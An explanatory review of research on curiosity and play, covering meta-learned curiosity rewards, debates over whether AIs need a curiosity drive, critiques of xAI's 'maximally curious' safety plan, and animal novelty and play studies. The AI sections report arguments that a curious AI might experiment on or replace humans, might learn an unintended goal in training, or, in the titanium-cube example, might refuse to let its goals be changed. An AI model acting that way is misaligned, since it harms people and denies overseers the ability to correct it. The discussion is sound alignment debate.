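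In one environment, each learner had 200 attempts at finding a hidden goal that stayed in the same place throughout the learner's life. The network came to reward visits to unvisited places until the learner found the goal, and then rewarded going straight back to it. Two hand-designed curiosity rewards kept encouraging exploration after the goal was found, which hindered the learner.

Another environment contained three objects whose values changed from one life to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The network rewarded learners for trying A and C, then for returning to whichever was better, and it penalised going to B. A newborn learner was as uncertain about B's value as about C's, but B could never be the best choice, so learning its value was useless. The network had produced a curiosity that roughly tracked the value of information,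 without being instructed to.

This is the section's best evidence for a separate drive, because the learner inside the system is rewarded for exploring whether or not it improves results. The same experiments show that a drive is only one way to retain the lesson that exploring helps. Zheng and colleagues also trained a network with memory to directly choose the actions that would maximize task reward over a lifetime. It explored without a separate reward for exploring, and it outperformed the learners that relied on a learned reward. But it did badly when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, while new learners could still learn from the learned reward what to look for. The learned reward also worked for learners that used a different learning algorithm. An inherited drive may therefore suit animals well, since offspring differ from their parents in body and brain and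 cannot inherit their parents' trained skills.

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, started from the hypothesis that curiosity evolved because exploring early in life helps later. They generated about 52,000 short programs that could compute a reward from an agent's experience, and tested half of them in a simple grid. The search scored each program by how many different squares the agent visited, so it selected for exploration directly and cannot show that success at other tasks produces it. The results do show that working curiosity can take many forms. In the best program, a network learns to predict the agent's action from what the agent sees, and the reward is high when the prediction changes sharply between moments. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had proposed this before.

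The discovered programs carried over to quite different bodies. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the top 16 averaged between about 589 and 651 points, compared with 319 to 525 for constant or random rewards and 628 to 693 for published algorithms. Alet and colleagues also searched for the best way to combine curiosity with task reward, this time on a task of landing a spacecraft. When the curiosity reward $i_t$ is small, the winning formula is approximately

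$$\hat r_t\approx\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)i_t+\frac{t}{T}\,r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and $T$ the length of the agent's life. The agent starts out driven almost entirely by curiosity and ends up driven almost entirely by the task.

More recent papers still differ on what the inherited preference would be. *BAMDP Shaping* treats some intrinsic rewards as signals of the value of information, which would make curiosity a substitute for calculating that value that takes less computation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature sets no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences. That conclusion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish a preference for information, because a preference for warmth and sugar would also satisfy it.

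Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that agents choose goals that they expect to go better than their current estimates suggest. If $V$ is the value an agent can obtain by pursuing a goal and $\hat V$ is its estimate of that value, the goal's appeal is $V-\hat V$, which falls to zero once the agent has mastered the goal. This keeps the agent moving on to new challenges. It also implies that agents will seek information when their estimates are too low and avoid it when their estimates are too high. Gershman cites people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid the genetic test. If he is right, the basic drive is for pleasant surprises, and whether it looks like curiosity depends on how optimistic the agent is.

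### Learning without a liking for it

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* in reply to people who argue that an AI must be curious like us in order to learn. He thinks they confuse the behaviour that helps a mind figure out the world with the drive that evolution used to produce this behaviour in humans, and with the value humans place on curiosity for its own sake. An effective AI will need the behaviour. It will have to notice surprises and attend to them until it can explain them. But it could do so because explanations help it get what it wants.

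Soares compares information-seeking with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee can reject plans that involve walking in front of trucks even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot fetch the coffee if a truck hits it. He argues only that AIs' need for a behaviour does not establish that they will have a drive for it, and leaves open whether they will.

He and Eliezer Yudkowsky go further in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge turns out to be useful in ways nobody can foresee. This seems to be a problem for any mind that relies on calculation instead. Someone curious may dig up a discoloured patch of ground and find treasure, although nothing about the patch suggested that digging was worthwhile. They answer that a mind could learn from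 many past cases that oddities are sometimes valuable for reasons that were not obvious beforehand. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom, but digging up discoloured ground only when this takes little effort.

Such a mind could also revise its policy much faster than evolution revises an instinct. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that human curiosity is well tuned even for humans, because people long enjoyed the idea that Thor throws lightning bolts but are often bored by the far more useful physics. A mind that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would have no reason to add a feeling of curiosity. They compare adding one to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors, when you already open them whenever you need to get in. Even an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient.

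They think a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by calculation, but they aren't certain, and they allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop instincts of its own. They are more confident that AIs won't care about the specifically human kind of curiosity. Only the first conclusion counts against the drive reading, because that reading does not require the drive to resemble ours.

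### Whether a good calculator would be curious anyway

The obvious reply to Soares's argument is that every real mind is limited. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* makes this point about reinforcement-learning agents, which in practice are always limited by their computation, data or representations. To compute the exact value of an observation, an agent would have to consider everything the observation might reveal and everything the agent might then do, which is infeasible outside a toy world. If only a perfect planner could manage without a drive for information, Soares's argument would apply to no mind that could exist.

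But a limited mind can hold its shortcuts as beliefs instead of desires. The bird with the poor memory could not represent that going round the corridors leads to worms, so the outer search had to make going round them rewarding. A mind that can generalise about its own past can instead believe, for instance, that one oddity in twenty is worth investigating. The two minds would behave alike until information stopped being useful. The mind with the belief would then lose interest once it realised this, while the bird would go on exploring. Limits therefore explain why minds need rules of thumb about what to investigate, but they make a drive necessary only in minds that cannot hold those rules as beliefs.

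One commenter on Soares's post felt strongly that powerful AIs will have curiosity drives by default, and asked how a mind could become good enough at planning to do without one. Curiosity adds to a learner's reward and lets it improve its models and abilities through free play, long before it can calculate how useful they will be. This is a better argument than the general appeal to limits, because it concerns the stage when a learner is least able to calculate. It also leaves open whether the drive would survive into maturity.

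Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that could calculate the value of information very well might not keep a separate drive to seek it, but another of their examples suggests otherwise. They imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes, and argue that it would refuse to become a mind that wants happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted discovery for its own sake would refuse to stop wanting it. They come close to granting this in a note, which says that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that do not otherwise prefer to seek information in an emotional way. So an AI could remain curious because of how it developed, even after it could calculate well enough not to need curiosity.

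Whether machines need a curiosity drive while they develop is less clear. According to a comment on the same post, curiosity emerges only where exploring is useful, which requires learnable novelty, memory and a long enough life. Machines can avoid several of these constraints. Kittens have to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into them, but a robot cat could receive a fully trained network on its first day. Many copies could pool their experience, learn from records of what humans have tried, or each stick to a different hypothesis while the population learns from the failures. Occasional random actions also work surprisingly well when there is enough experience to share.

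The comment fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that their learned reward had its clearest advantage when the agent's actions or way of learning changed. Young animals always face such a change, so it is reasonable to expect a drive in animals that are born unskilled and learn for a long time. The usefulness of information gives much less reason to expect one in every evolved mind, and whether a trained machine has one depends on how it was trained.

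### The proposal to make AI safe by making it curious

In July 2023 Elon Musk proposed that his new company, xAI, should build an AI that is "maximally curious" and tries to understand the universe. Musk expected such an AI to favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not" (quoted in Scott Alexander, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, 2023). He preferred this to programming in a morality, which raises the question of whose morality to use, and he worried that an AI trained to be good might turn into the opposite. xAI would try to instil curiosity, so the plan did not require it to arise by itself, but it did require that a curious mind would leave people alive and well.

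Alexander shares Musk's affection for curiosity, but replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might need fewer resources to learn from simulated people than from real ones. Even if flourishing did interest it, it would eventually learn all it could and turn to something else. Soares adds in a footnote that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

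The research on learned rewards supports the worry about fading interest. Zheng and colleagues' network stopped rewarding exploration once the learner had found its goal, and in Gershman's model a mastered goal has no appeal. Alexander also raises a different danger, from measures of interest that never fade. By some formal measures random noise is more complex than a human being, so an AI that pursued complexity might try to replace people with noise. Musk's plan needs a measure that always ranks free and healthy people as the most interesting use of their atoms, and none of the rewards in these experiments comes close.

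Alexander's other objection is that nobody could reliably build an AI with the intended kind of curiosity. If xAI rewarded an AI for everything that looked curious, and the AI uncovered Mayan cities and sent probes to Neptune's moons, it might have learned the curiosity its trainers intended. It might equally have learned the goal of knowing where every atom in the solar system is, which is easiest if the solar system is empty. The two AIs could behave identically throughout training. Alexander acknowledges that this problem affects any goal a company might choose, but he thinks a plan built on curiosity makes it harder to recover from a mistake, because a person who controls an AI that follows orders can tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

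Much of the danger Alexander describes comes from the word "maximally". An AI that also cared about people would have a reason not to experiment on them, however interesting they were. He calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it is not the whole plan for keeping people safe.

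## Surveying how animals respond to new things

If a drive to explore is most useful to animals that start life unskilled and learn for a long time, species with different ways of life should differ in their interest in new things. Biologists usually look for such differences by putting an unfamiliar object near an animal and recording what it does. They have tested some groups of animals far more than others, and the test is a poor measure of curiosity in the strict sense.

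### What a novel-object test measures

The researcher typically times how long the animal takes to turn towards the object and to touch it, and how long it then stays with the object. Leaving the object in place, or offering a series of objects, shows how quickly interest fades (habituation). A fast approach counts as neophilia (attraction to new things) and avoidance as neophobia (aversion to them). An animal can show both at once. An orangutan, for example, may approach an object while making alarm calls, and may or may not then examine it. Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans’ curiosity*, therefore measured approach, agitation and exploration separately.

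An animal may approach a new object for reasons other than curiosity. It may be hungry and checking for food, unafraid because it is used to harmless objects, or bored enough to welcome anything. *Curiosity in zebrafish (Danio rerio)?* (Franks, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which mink from bare cages explored new things more indiscriminately than mink from enriched ones. A glance is even weaker evidence of curiosity, since according to *To know or not to know?* such orienting responses fade rapidly and involve only a very general form of learning. Novelty also depends on what an animal has already encountered, as *Spontaneous object recognition* points out, and researchers rarely know the full history of a zoo or wild-caught animal.

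*Ecological Plasticity, Neophobia, and Resource Use in Birds* (Greenberg, 1990) describes a way to reduce the problem of hunger. The ornithologist Russell Greenberg gave hungry birds a familiar cup of food, sometimes with a strange object beside it. Because the food was equally attractive each time, he could attribute any extra delay in feeding to the object. This tests neophobia well but tells us less about curiosity. A bird might feed at once because it has no interest in the object, or late because it was inspecting it. Greenberg checked whether inspection explained the delay in his slower species and ruled it out.

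Familiar objects are also a useful control. In a comparison of captive primates described in a University of Girona report, macaques handled objects less than bonobos, orangutans, gorillas and capuchins. The species did not differ in how likely they were to interact with *new* objects, and neither diet nor social rank explained the variation. Without familiar objects, the macaques' general lack of interest in objects could have been mistaken for a lack of interest in novelty.

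### Zoos, fish tanks and bird cages

The classic survey is *Curiosity in Zoo Animals*, which Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges published in 1966. They gave animals of more than 100 species wooden blocks, steel chains, dowels, rubber tubing and a crumpled ball of paper, roughly scaled to body size, and scored how much each animal looked at and handled them. Primates were by far the most responsive and reptiles were mostly indifferent, according to Improbable Research's *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015). But an Orinoco crocodile lunged at, pushed and bit everything it was given. The kangaroos hardly reacted, except that two males chewed the paper. The crocodile may have been attacking prey and the kangaroos may have been eating, so even vigorous contact with an object isn't necessarily investigation.

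Hall, Melfi and colleagues ran a smaller survey at Taronga Zoo in Sydney (*Curious creatures*, 2018). They gave six species one object a day for 15 minutes: an orange cork block, a striped foam ring that an experimenter tugged along by a rope, and a mirror. The table shows how many animals interacted with each object.

| Species (animals observed) | Block | Moving ring | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
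| Barbary sheep (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-tailed black cockatoos (7) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indian star tortoises (5) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Little penguins (7) | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Red kangaroos (5) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ring-tailed lemurs (8) | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Lemurs appeared the most curious species when tested with the block, and penguins did when tested with the mirror. The moving ring kept the penguins in the water, perhaps because they have predators on land. The scoring also favored the mirror, because an animal that followed its reflection without touching the glass counted as interacting. Hall and colleagues tested one group per species, so they could not tell whether differences came from the species or from their housing. The lemurs and kangaroos, which responded to all three objects, lived in enclosures that visitors walk through, while the cockatoos had little experience of artificial objects.

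Franks and colleagues tried to distinguish a search for information from a desire for stimulation. They kept zebrafish in six planted tanks of ten fish and lowered 30 objects into each tank, one at a time, for ten minutes each. The first fish usually arrived within a second. Because one of the ten fish might already have been nearby by chance, they also compared the number of fish near the object with the number in the same area beforehand. For the first ten objects, there were on average 0.77 more fish at the start of a presentation and 0.36 more near the end. For the last ten, there was no clear increase at either time.

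Early in the series, only some objects held the fish's attention across tanks, and the identity of the object accounted for 11% of the variation in interest. Franks and colleagues interpret this selective, lasting interest as information-seeking, and the brief, indiscriminate visits to later objects as closer to stimulation-seeking. A fixed liking for certain smells or shapes cannot fully explain the results, because different tanks received the objects in different orders, and an object that attracted fish early in the series did not do so late in it. The researchers suspect that the fish were partly learning what the procedure involved. Human ratings of how complex, unnatural or predator-like the objects were did not predict which ones interested the fish.

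The ManyBirds Project applied Greenberg's method on a much larger scale. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, pooled tests of 1,439 birds from 136 species and 25 orders. Each bird's score was how much longer it took to touch familiar food with a novel object beside it than without one. Individuals were fairly consistent when retested about two weeks later, and differences between species were consistent too. Grebes and flamingos were the most neophobic and falcons and pheasants among the least, according to the University of Exeter's *Major new study discovers diet and migratory behaviour shape neophobia*. This is the best comparative evidence on fear of new objects, but it does not show which birds were interested in them.

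### Bees, octopuses and the gaps

None of these surveys included invertebrates. The best-studied invertebrate explorers are honeybee scouts, foragers that search for new flowers instead of following other bees' dances to known ones, as recruits do. Liang and colleagues found that the brains of scouts and recruits differ in chemical systems also involved in novelty-seeking in vertebrates, and suggested that scouts seek novelty. *Search Behavior of Individual Foragers Involves Neurotransmitter Systems Characteristic for Social Scouting* treats the behaviour as a set of separate routines, such as a flight pattern and heightened attention to sights and smells. *A Multiscale Review of Behavioral Variation in Collective Foraging Behavior* reports that scouts' brains also contain more of two other signalling chemicals, tyramine and octopamine.

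A bee may scout without having a lasting taste for novelty. *Characterization of Genomic Variants Associated with Scout and Recruit Behavioral Castes* reports that the number of scouts depends on the colony's needs and genetic diversity, and that some apparent scouts may be recruits that got lost and found a different food source. Scouts are also looking for food, so their search is useful to the colony whether or not they like new places.

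Researchers have adapted vertebrate tests for octopuses. *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance* describes a version of Greenberg's test that compares how fast an octopus attacks a crab with and without a strange object beside it. In *Novel object recognition in Octopus maya*, Vergara-Ovalle, Ayala-Guerrero and colleagues (2023) tested memory in a second species by using the animals' spontaneous reactions to a new object. These tests cannot show how common such responses are among cephalopods, let alone among snails and clams.

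Coverage of vertebrates is patchy too. A review cited by Miller and colleagues found that research on bird cognition between 2015 and 2020 included only about 1% of bird species and came mostly from four countries. Reptiles' reputation for indifference is based on few tests. In *Fear of the new?*, Szabo and Ringler (2022) found that the geckos they tested hesitated to attack new prey, feed near new objects and enter a new space. An observer who recorded only whether an animal made contact with something new could mistake such caution for a failure to notice it.

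### Why some species are warier than others

Greenberg proposed that neophobia limits what a bird eats and where it feeds. On his account, young birds explore widely while their parents still feed them, and become warier as they mature. An adult with strong neophobia keeps to the foods and feeding places it learned when young and remains a specialist, while a less fearful adult keeps adding new ones.

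He tested the idea on two warblers that winter in the same Panamanian forests. Bay-breasted warblers eat many things and will raid garbage cans and dog dishes, while chestnut-sided warblers are more specialised. Given ten strange objects with mealworms hidden in them, both species approached between five and six on average. The bay-breasted warblers tried to feed at four of them, while the chestnut-sided warblers, which often advanced and retreated repeatedly, tried to feed at only one. Counting approaches alone would have missed this difference.

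The ManyBirds results fit Greenberg's account. Miller and colleagues counted how many of seven kinds of food each species eats, and the delay was about 62 seconds shorter for each additional kind. The trend came from species that eat up to five kinds. Only three species had broader diets, and two of those were highly neophobic.

The correlation does not show which came first. Fear of novelty might keep a species specialised, or specialisation might make that fear less harmful, because a bird that already has the right food gains little by sampling others. The same is true of the cactus bees that ignore other flowers.

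Greenberg's own work with sparrows is harder to reconcile with his hypothesis. Wild swamp sparrows, which specialise in marshes, are warier of new objects than the more adaptable song sparrows. But when he raised both species by hand under identical conditions, the song sparrows were warier. In *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds*, Greenberg (1999) concedes that this damages the simplest form of the hypothesis, since the difference between wild birds may result from their experience. The reversal might also be an artefact of the laboratory. He thought the most convincing test would be to have each species raise the other's chicks, which is very difficult.

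Heredity seems to matter more for what some young birds explore. Hand-reared worm-eating warblers preferred to investigate dead curled leaves, where adults of their species find insects, and they ranked other objects in nearly the same order even when raised in isolation. Carolina chickadees, which forage more broadly, shared preferences with the birds they grew up with but much less with other groups. The warblers' exploration resembles that of the learners whose reward Zheng and colleagues evolved. Those learners tried only objects that might be worth having.

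Danger may also explain why some animals are more neophobic than others. Miller and colleagues describe evidence that fish and amphibians from places with many predators are more neophobic. Migrants should also be cautious, because they keep arriving in places whose risks they don't know. In the ManyBirds data, migrants delayed about 136 seconds longer than species that stay put, but the plausible range was wide, from 6 to 275 seconds. Migrants were also slower to feed when there was no object, and in the analysis that treated the two conditions separately, the object did not clearly delay them more than it delayed other birds. Some of what looks like fear of novelty in migrants may therefore be general caution.

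How long information stays useful may also matter. A parrot that lives in one place all year can use what it learns there for longer than a nomad can, just as trying the new patch in the earlier example is worthwhile only if enough days remain. Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2005), in *Exploration of environmental changes relates to lifestyle*, predicted that resident parrots would investigate changes to a familiar environment sooner than nomads. They tested ten species, and on average the residents did reach new objects sooner. Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2012), in *Residency and a broad feeding spectrum are related to extensive spatial exploration*, linked both a settled life and a broad diet to more exploration of space. Because the 2005 prediction came before the test, the result supports the idea that curiosity in evolved minds depends on the value of information more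 than an explanation invented afterwards would, although nobody calculated that value.

Other predictions had less support. Miller and colleagues expected birds that live around people to be less neophobic, but found no such effect across their 136 species. *Development of cognition in corvids*, however, describes an earlier comparison of ten species of the crow family in which those that use urban habitats were less neophobic than those that don't. One theory predicted that large birds would be bolder because they have fewer predators, and another that they would be more cautious because they live longer. The survey found no effect of size, though an effect in either direction would have fit one of the theories. The idea that animals grow warier with age also has exceptions. Ravens become more neophobic as they mature, but young ʻalalā, the crows of Hawaii, are more neophobic than adults.

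### Orangutans in the forest and in the zoo

Orangutans' responses to new things can differ greatly between the wild and captivity. Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, put strange objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed the animals' responses. Wild orangutans in Borneo and Sumatra came gradually closer over several months but avoided touching the objects. Orangutans in two zoos approached immediately.

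Schuppli and colleagues then tested 23 wild Sumatran orangutans with a less alien object, a hanging log with honey in a hole and honeycomb on the outside. The orangutans looked at the log in 68% of 170 trials, approached it in 64% and touched it in only 8%. When they did touch it, they often used a tool instead of a hand. The honey makes it hard to say whether they approached to eat or to investigate. They were cautious even though they had noticed the log. Young orangutans watched it for almost four minutes on average, compared with about half a minute for adult males. The young also approached sooner than the males but showed more signs of agitation.

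Orangutans also watched a new object longer and came closer to it when a companion approached it. When the forest held more fruit, they looked longer but were slower to approach. Hunger may therefore push an animal towards a new object while leaving it less time to study it. A test that recorded only looking time or only speed of approach would give a misleading picture of how food affects curiosity.

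Wild and zoo-housed orangutans also differ in their everyday behaviour. In *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025) recorded about 12,000 episodes of 51 orangutans exploring objects. Those in zoos explored objects more often and used 123 different actions, compared with 63 in the wild. They used more actions per episode even with natural objects available in both settings. Episodes lasted about as long in both settings, and the actions both groups performed appeared at similar ages.

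Zoo orangutans have regular meals and no predators, and they often have both hands free because they spend more time on the ground. Forss and colleagues add the social explanation that wild orangutans learn from other orangutans what is safe, and that in zoos human keepers become additional role models. In support of this, *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* reports that wild vervets used to people responded more positively to new items than wild vervets that were not, although both groups faced similar natural risks. *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans* reports that experience with people helps to explain differences in exploration and problem-solving among captive orangutans.

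A single score therefore cannot describe a species' curiosity. Orangutans explore more in captivity, where exploring is less risky, which gives the pay-off reading some support. The evidence is ambiguous for the drive reading, because captivity might release an interest in new things that danger suppresses in the forest, or it might make the animals so bored that almost any object is a relief. To test whether an animal wants information for its own sake, researchers must offer it choices in which it gains nothing else.

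### Counting how often it evolved

Related species are not independent evidence. Suppose twenty species of parrot approach new objects and twenty species of duck avoid them. The parrots may all have inherited their boldness from one common ancestor. The forty species would then amount to little more than one comparison, and any other difference between parrots and ducks could explain the result. Miller and colleagues reduced this problem by including the birds' family tree in their statistical models. The zoo surveys did not, so their rankings of whole groups provide little evidence of why the groups differ.

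Captivity also distorts comparisons between species. About 90% of the ManyBirds subjects lived in zoos or laboratories. If captivity made every species bolder by the same amount, their ranking would not change, but it stresses some species more than others. A ranking of captive animals may therefore partly measure how well each species copes with captivity.

Curiosity can also look more widespread than it is if researchers don't publish cases where animals failed to respond. A researcher whose lizards ignore a toy has less to write about than one whose octopus seizes it, and may decide that the toy was unsuitable. Hall and colleagues did report that their sheep and cockatoos touched nothing, but could not say whether the animals lacked curiosity or the objects lacked appeal. That caution is reasonable in any one case, but if it were applied to every case, no result could refute the claim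 that all animals are curious. Researchers therefore need to choose objects in advance that suit each species' senses, and commit to publishing whatever they find.

Even a perfect survey that found exploration in every animal would not show that it had evolved many times. All living animals share ancestors, and if an early one explored, its descendants may have inherited the behavior. That would count as only one case for a prediction about life on other planets. Liang and colleagues reported similarities between the brains of scout bees and novelty-seeking vertebrates. These fit shared inheritance, though evolution might also have adapted the same ancient chemistry for exploration twice.

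Octopuses are a better place to look for a second origin of curiosity, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably much simpler than either. To argue that curiosity evolved separately in the two lineages, biologists would need to find the same kind of exploration in both, using tests that rule out hunger and lack of fear as explanations. They would also need to show that it is absent from enough of the branches in between, including the octopus's mollusc relatives, to make shared inheritance unlikely.

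## Surveying which animals play

A novel-object test can't easily distinguish curiosity from hunger, lack of fear or attraction to strange things. Studying play avoids some of these problems, because a playing animal is usually fed and calm and often returns to things it already knows. But observers long identified play by how much fun an animal seemed to be having, which made them more likely to recognise it in animals that resemble us.

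### Five criteria and two cases

Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, counts behaviour as play only if it meets five criteria:

1. It is not fully functional where it occurs, so at least part of it does nothing for the animal's current survival.
2. It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself.
3. It differs from the serious version of the behaviour in form or timing. It may be exaggerated, awkward or incomplete, or appear unusually early in life.
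4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid form.
5. It starts when the animal is fed, healthy and free of severe stress.

An observer can apply these criteria to a turtle without guessing how the turtle feels. They are also broad enough that Burghardt counts an infant's learning to walk as play, along with much of what adults do, from doodling to gourmet cooking.

Play fighting between young rats is a clear case. One rat pounces at the nape of another's neck, the other rolls onto its back and counterattacks, and they may swap roles several times. Adults make the same contact before mating, but juveniles do it earlier in life, in varying sequences and without mating afterwards. Play fighting also meets the other two criteria. Experiments cited in *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022) found that rats come to prefer a place where they have played, and that they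 play less when they are hungry, have been restrained or can smell a predator. Even so, some researchers called the behaviour immature aggression. According to Pellis and Pellis in *Play Behavior*, the dispute ended only when there was overwhelming evidence that play and aggression engage different brain mechanisms.

Young cockroaches are a doubtful case. They go through the motions of serious fighting without the usual outcomes, apparently for their own sake. Robert Fagen, who wrote a standard work on animal play in 1981, did not count this as play, but Pellis and Pellis point out that almost anyone would if two puppies did it. The cockroaches seem to meet the first three criteria. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know whether stress suppresses the behaviour and whether it is more than immature fighting.

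Two of the criteria are hard to apply even to familiar animals. Some adults use play to gain immediate benefits, so their play has a function. Mild stress can also encourage play, so an observer has to judge how much stress is too much.

### What an object does and what one can do with it

In the 1960s, the psychologist Corinne Hutt distinguished exploration from play by watching nursery-school children with an unfamiliar toy, a box with a lever that could sound a bell or a buzzer. The children first inspected it intently, as if asking what it did. Once they knew, they relaxed and worked the lever into games, as if asking what they could do with it. Inspection declined as the toy became familiar, while play increased for several sessions before also declining.

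*The Case for Octopus Consciousness* distinguishes exploration, in which an animal discovers an object's affordances (what it could use the object for), from object play, in which it manipulates those affordances. Because play tends to come later, a ten-minute novel-object test may record only exploration.

### Vertebrates

Biologists recognise three main kinds of animal play, which are locomotor play such as leaping and twisting, play with objects, and social play such as chasing and wrestling. Many placental mammals play, and some orders show all three kinds. According to Burghardt, kangaroos, wombats and Tasmanian devils play too, but marsupials as a group show far less variety than dogs, monkeys and otters. Even the platypus appears to play socially. Play is widespread in birds but less common than in placental mammals. However, keas (New Zealand parrots) and ravens play in more complex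 ways than most mammals.

Most of the evidence for play in reptiles comes from striking observations of individual animals. A young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington shook old shoes and drink cans as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them, and played tug-of-war with her favourite keeper. A turtle at the same zoo banged a basketball around its tank for years. Discover's *Non-mammals Like to Play, Too* describes how a gecko slipped out of its collar on an uncrewed Russian spacecraft in 2013, and other geckos pushed the floating collar around and pinned it down. Reports on fish are similar. *Gills Just Want to Have Fun* mentions three cichlids that repeatedly knocked over self-righting thermometers, and elephant fish that pushed twigs around their tanks even when they weren't hungry.

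Researchers disagree about how common play is. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, says that most vertebrates play. Pellis told Knowable Magazine that play is somewhat rare among animals, and that people are unlikely to meet a playful rattlesnake or bullfrog. The answer depends largely on whether one counts broad groups or individual species. Mammals, birds, reptiles and fish all include species that play, but play in three cichlids is weak evidence that the many thousands of other fish species play.

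### Octopuses

Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006), in *When do octopuses play?*, gave each of 14 common octopuses two Lego objects and two kinds of food, presenting each item on seven consecutive days under two levels of food deprivation. Nine showed play-like behaviour with the Lego, mostly on days three to six, after a period of exploration. Hutt also saw exploration come before play in children. Hunger, age and sex made no significant difference to the octopuses' play.

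An octopus might instead be treating the Lego as prey. In a companion paper on the same kind of experiment, *Exploration and Habituation in Intact Free Moving Octopus vulgaris*, Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006) compared how the animals handled Lego and food. A typical contact lasted about ten seconds with Lego and at least seven minutes with a clam or mussel. The octopuses also touched the Lego three to four times as often as the food. They evidently could tell the two apart, so it is unlikely that they were trying to hunt the Lego. Boredom is harder to rule out, even though the tanks contained sand, rocks and algae.

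Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025), in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*, trained nine octopuses to open a test tube of shrimp, and three learned to unscrew the cap. After eating, all three played with the loose cap, letting it float off in the current, catching it and letting it go again more than five times in a row. Only those three ever had a loose cap, so the study doesn't show whether most octopuses would play with one. The players may also have been unusually bold, since octopuses that hid from their handlers showed no sign of play.

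### Bumblebees with balls

Galpayage Dona and colleagues had noticed bumblebees rolling small balls for no apparent benefit during an earlier experiment. To find out why, they connected a nest to a feeding area by a clear path, with nine loose wooden balls on one side and nine fixed ones on the other. The bees had access for three hours a day over 18 days, and 45 of them rolled balls a total of 910 times, ranging from one to 117 times per bee.

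Before rolling a ball for the first time, bees entered the areas with loose and fixed balls about equally often. Afterwards they made 1,467 visits to the loose balls and 952 to the fixed ones, a reliable but moderate preference of about 61%. In a separate experiment, 42 bees reached their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, and only one colour came with loose balls. When the bees later chose between empty chambers of each colour, their choices shifted towards the colour they associated with balls. This suggests that something about the balls was rewarding. But the other chamber had been empty during training, so a liking for any object could have produced the same result. The comparison between loose and fixed balls is better evidence that the bees liked rolling them.

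The researchers tested several other explanations for the ball rolling. If the bees were looking for food, they should have extended their tongues or bitten the balls, and none did. If they were clearing clutter, they should have moved the balls out of the way, but they rolled them in various directions, including towards the path. If the males were trying to mate, they should have exposed their genitals, but none did so on a ball. The males rolled balls 330 times and made only 16 mating attempts, all with real females. The researchers could not rule out that the bees rolled balls because they lacked stimulation in captivity.

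Rolling peaked when bees were three to seven days old. To separate the effects of age and familiarity, the researchers ran another experiment with 13 bees at most three days old and 33 more than ten days old. The young bees averaged 11 rolls each, compared with four for the older bees.

### Fruit flies on a carousel

In *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025) placed 190 flies, one at a time, under a glass dome about a centimetre high with a rotating disc in the floor. They filmed each fly for 3 to 14 days. Some flies avoided the disc, while others visited it repeatedly and stayed on it for long periods.

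The flies that kept returning to the disc seldom landed on it by accident, according to Leipzig University (2025), which says the researchers could distinguish flies that walked onto the disc from flies that jumped onto it in an uncoordinated way. A preference for one part of the floor cannot explain their behaviour either, because when two discs took turns rotating, flies followed the motion from one to the other. A simple attraction to movement might explain it. Some flies avoided the disc, which is evidence against a reflex common to all flies, but individual flies could differ in how strongly they respond to movement.

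### How many times play evolved

Octopuses and vertebrates probably evolved play separately. Kuba and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the two inherited play from a common ancestor, because that ancestor might not have had the necessary cognitive capacity. If the octopus evidence is sound and all vertebrate play goes back to one early vertebrate, play evolved at least twice. If the evidence for bees and flies is also sound, the minimum rises to about three times, or four if the two insects evolved play separately.

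The number of origins could be much higher. If most fish, amphibians and reptiles really do not play, then mammals and birds probably evolved play independently, and the playful turtles, lizards and cichlids may have too, which would make seven or more origins. Pellis and Pellis also argue that the three kinds of play can evolve separately. Rodents, for example, have plenty of social and locomotor play but little or no object play. Counting each kind separately would raise the total further.

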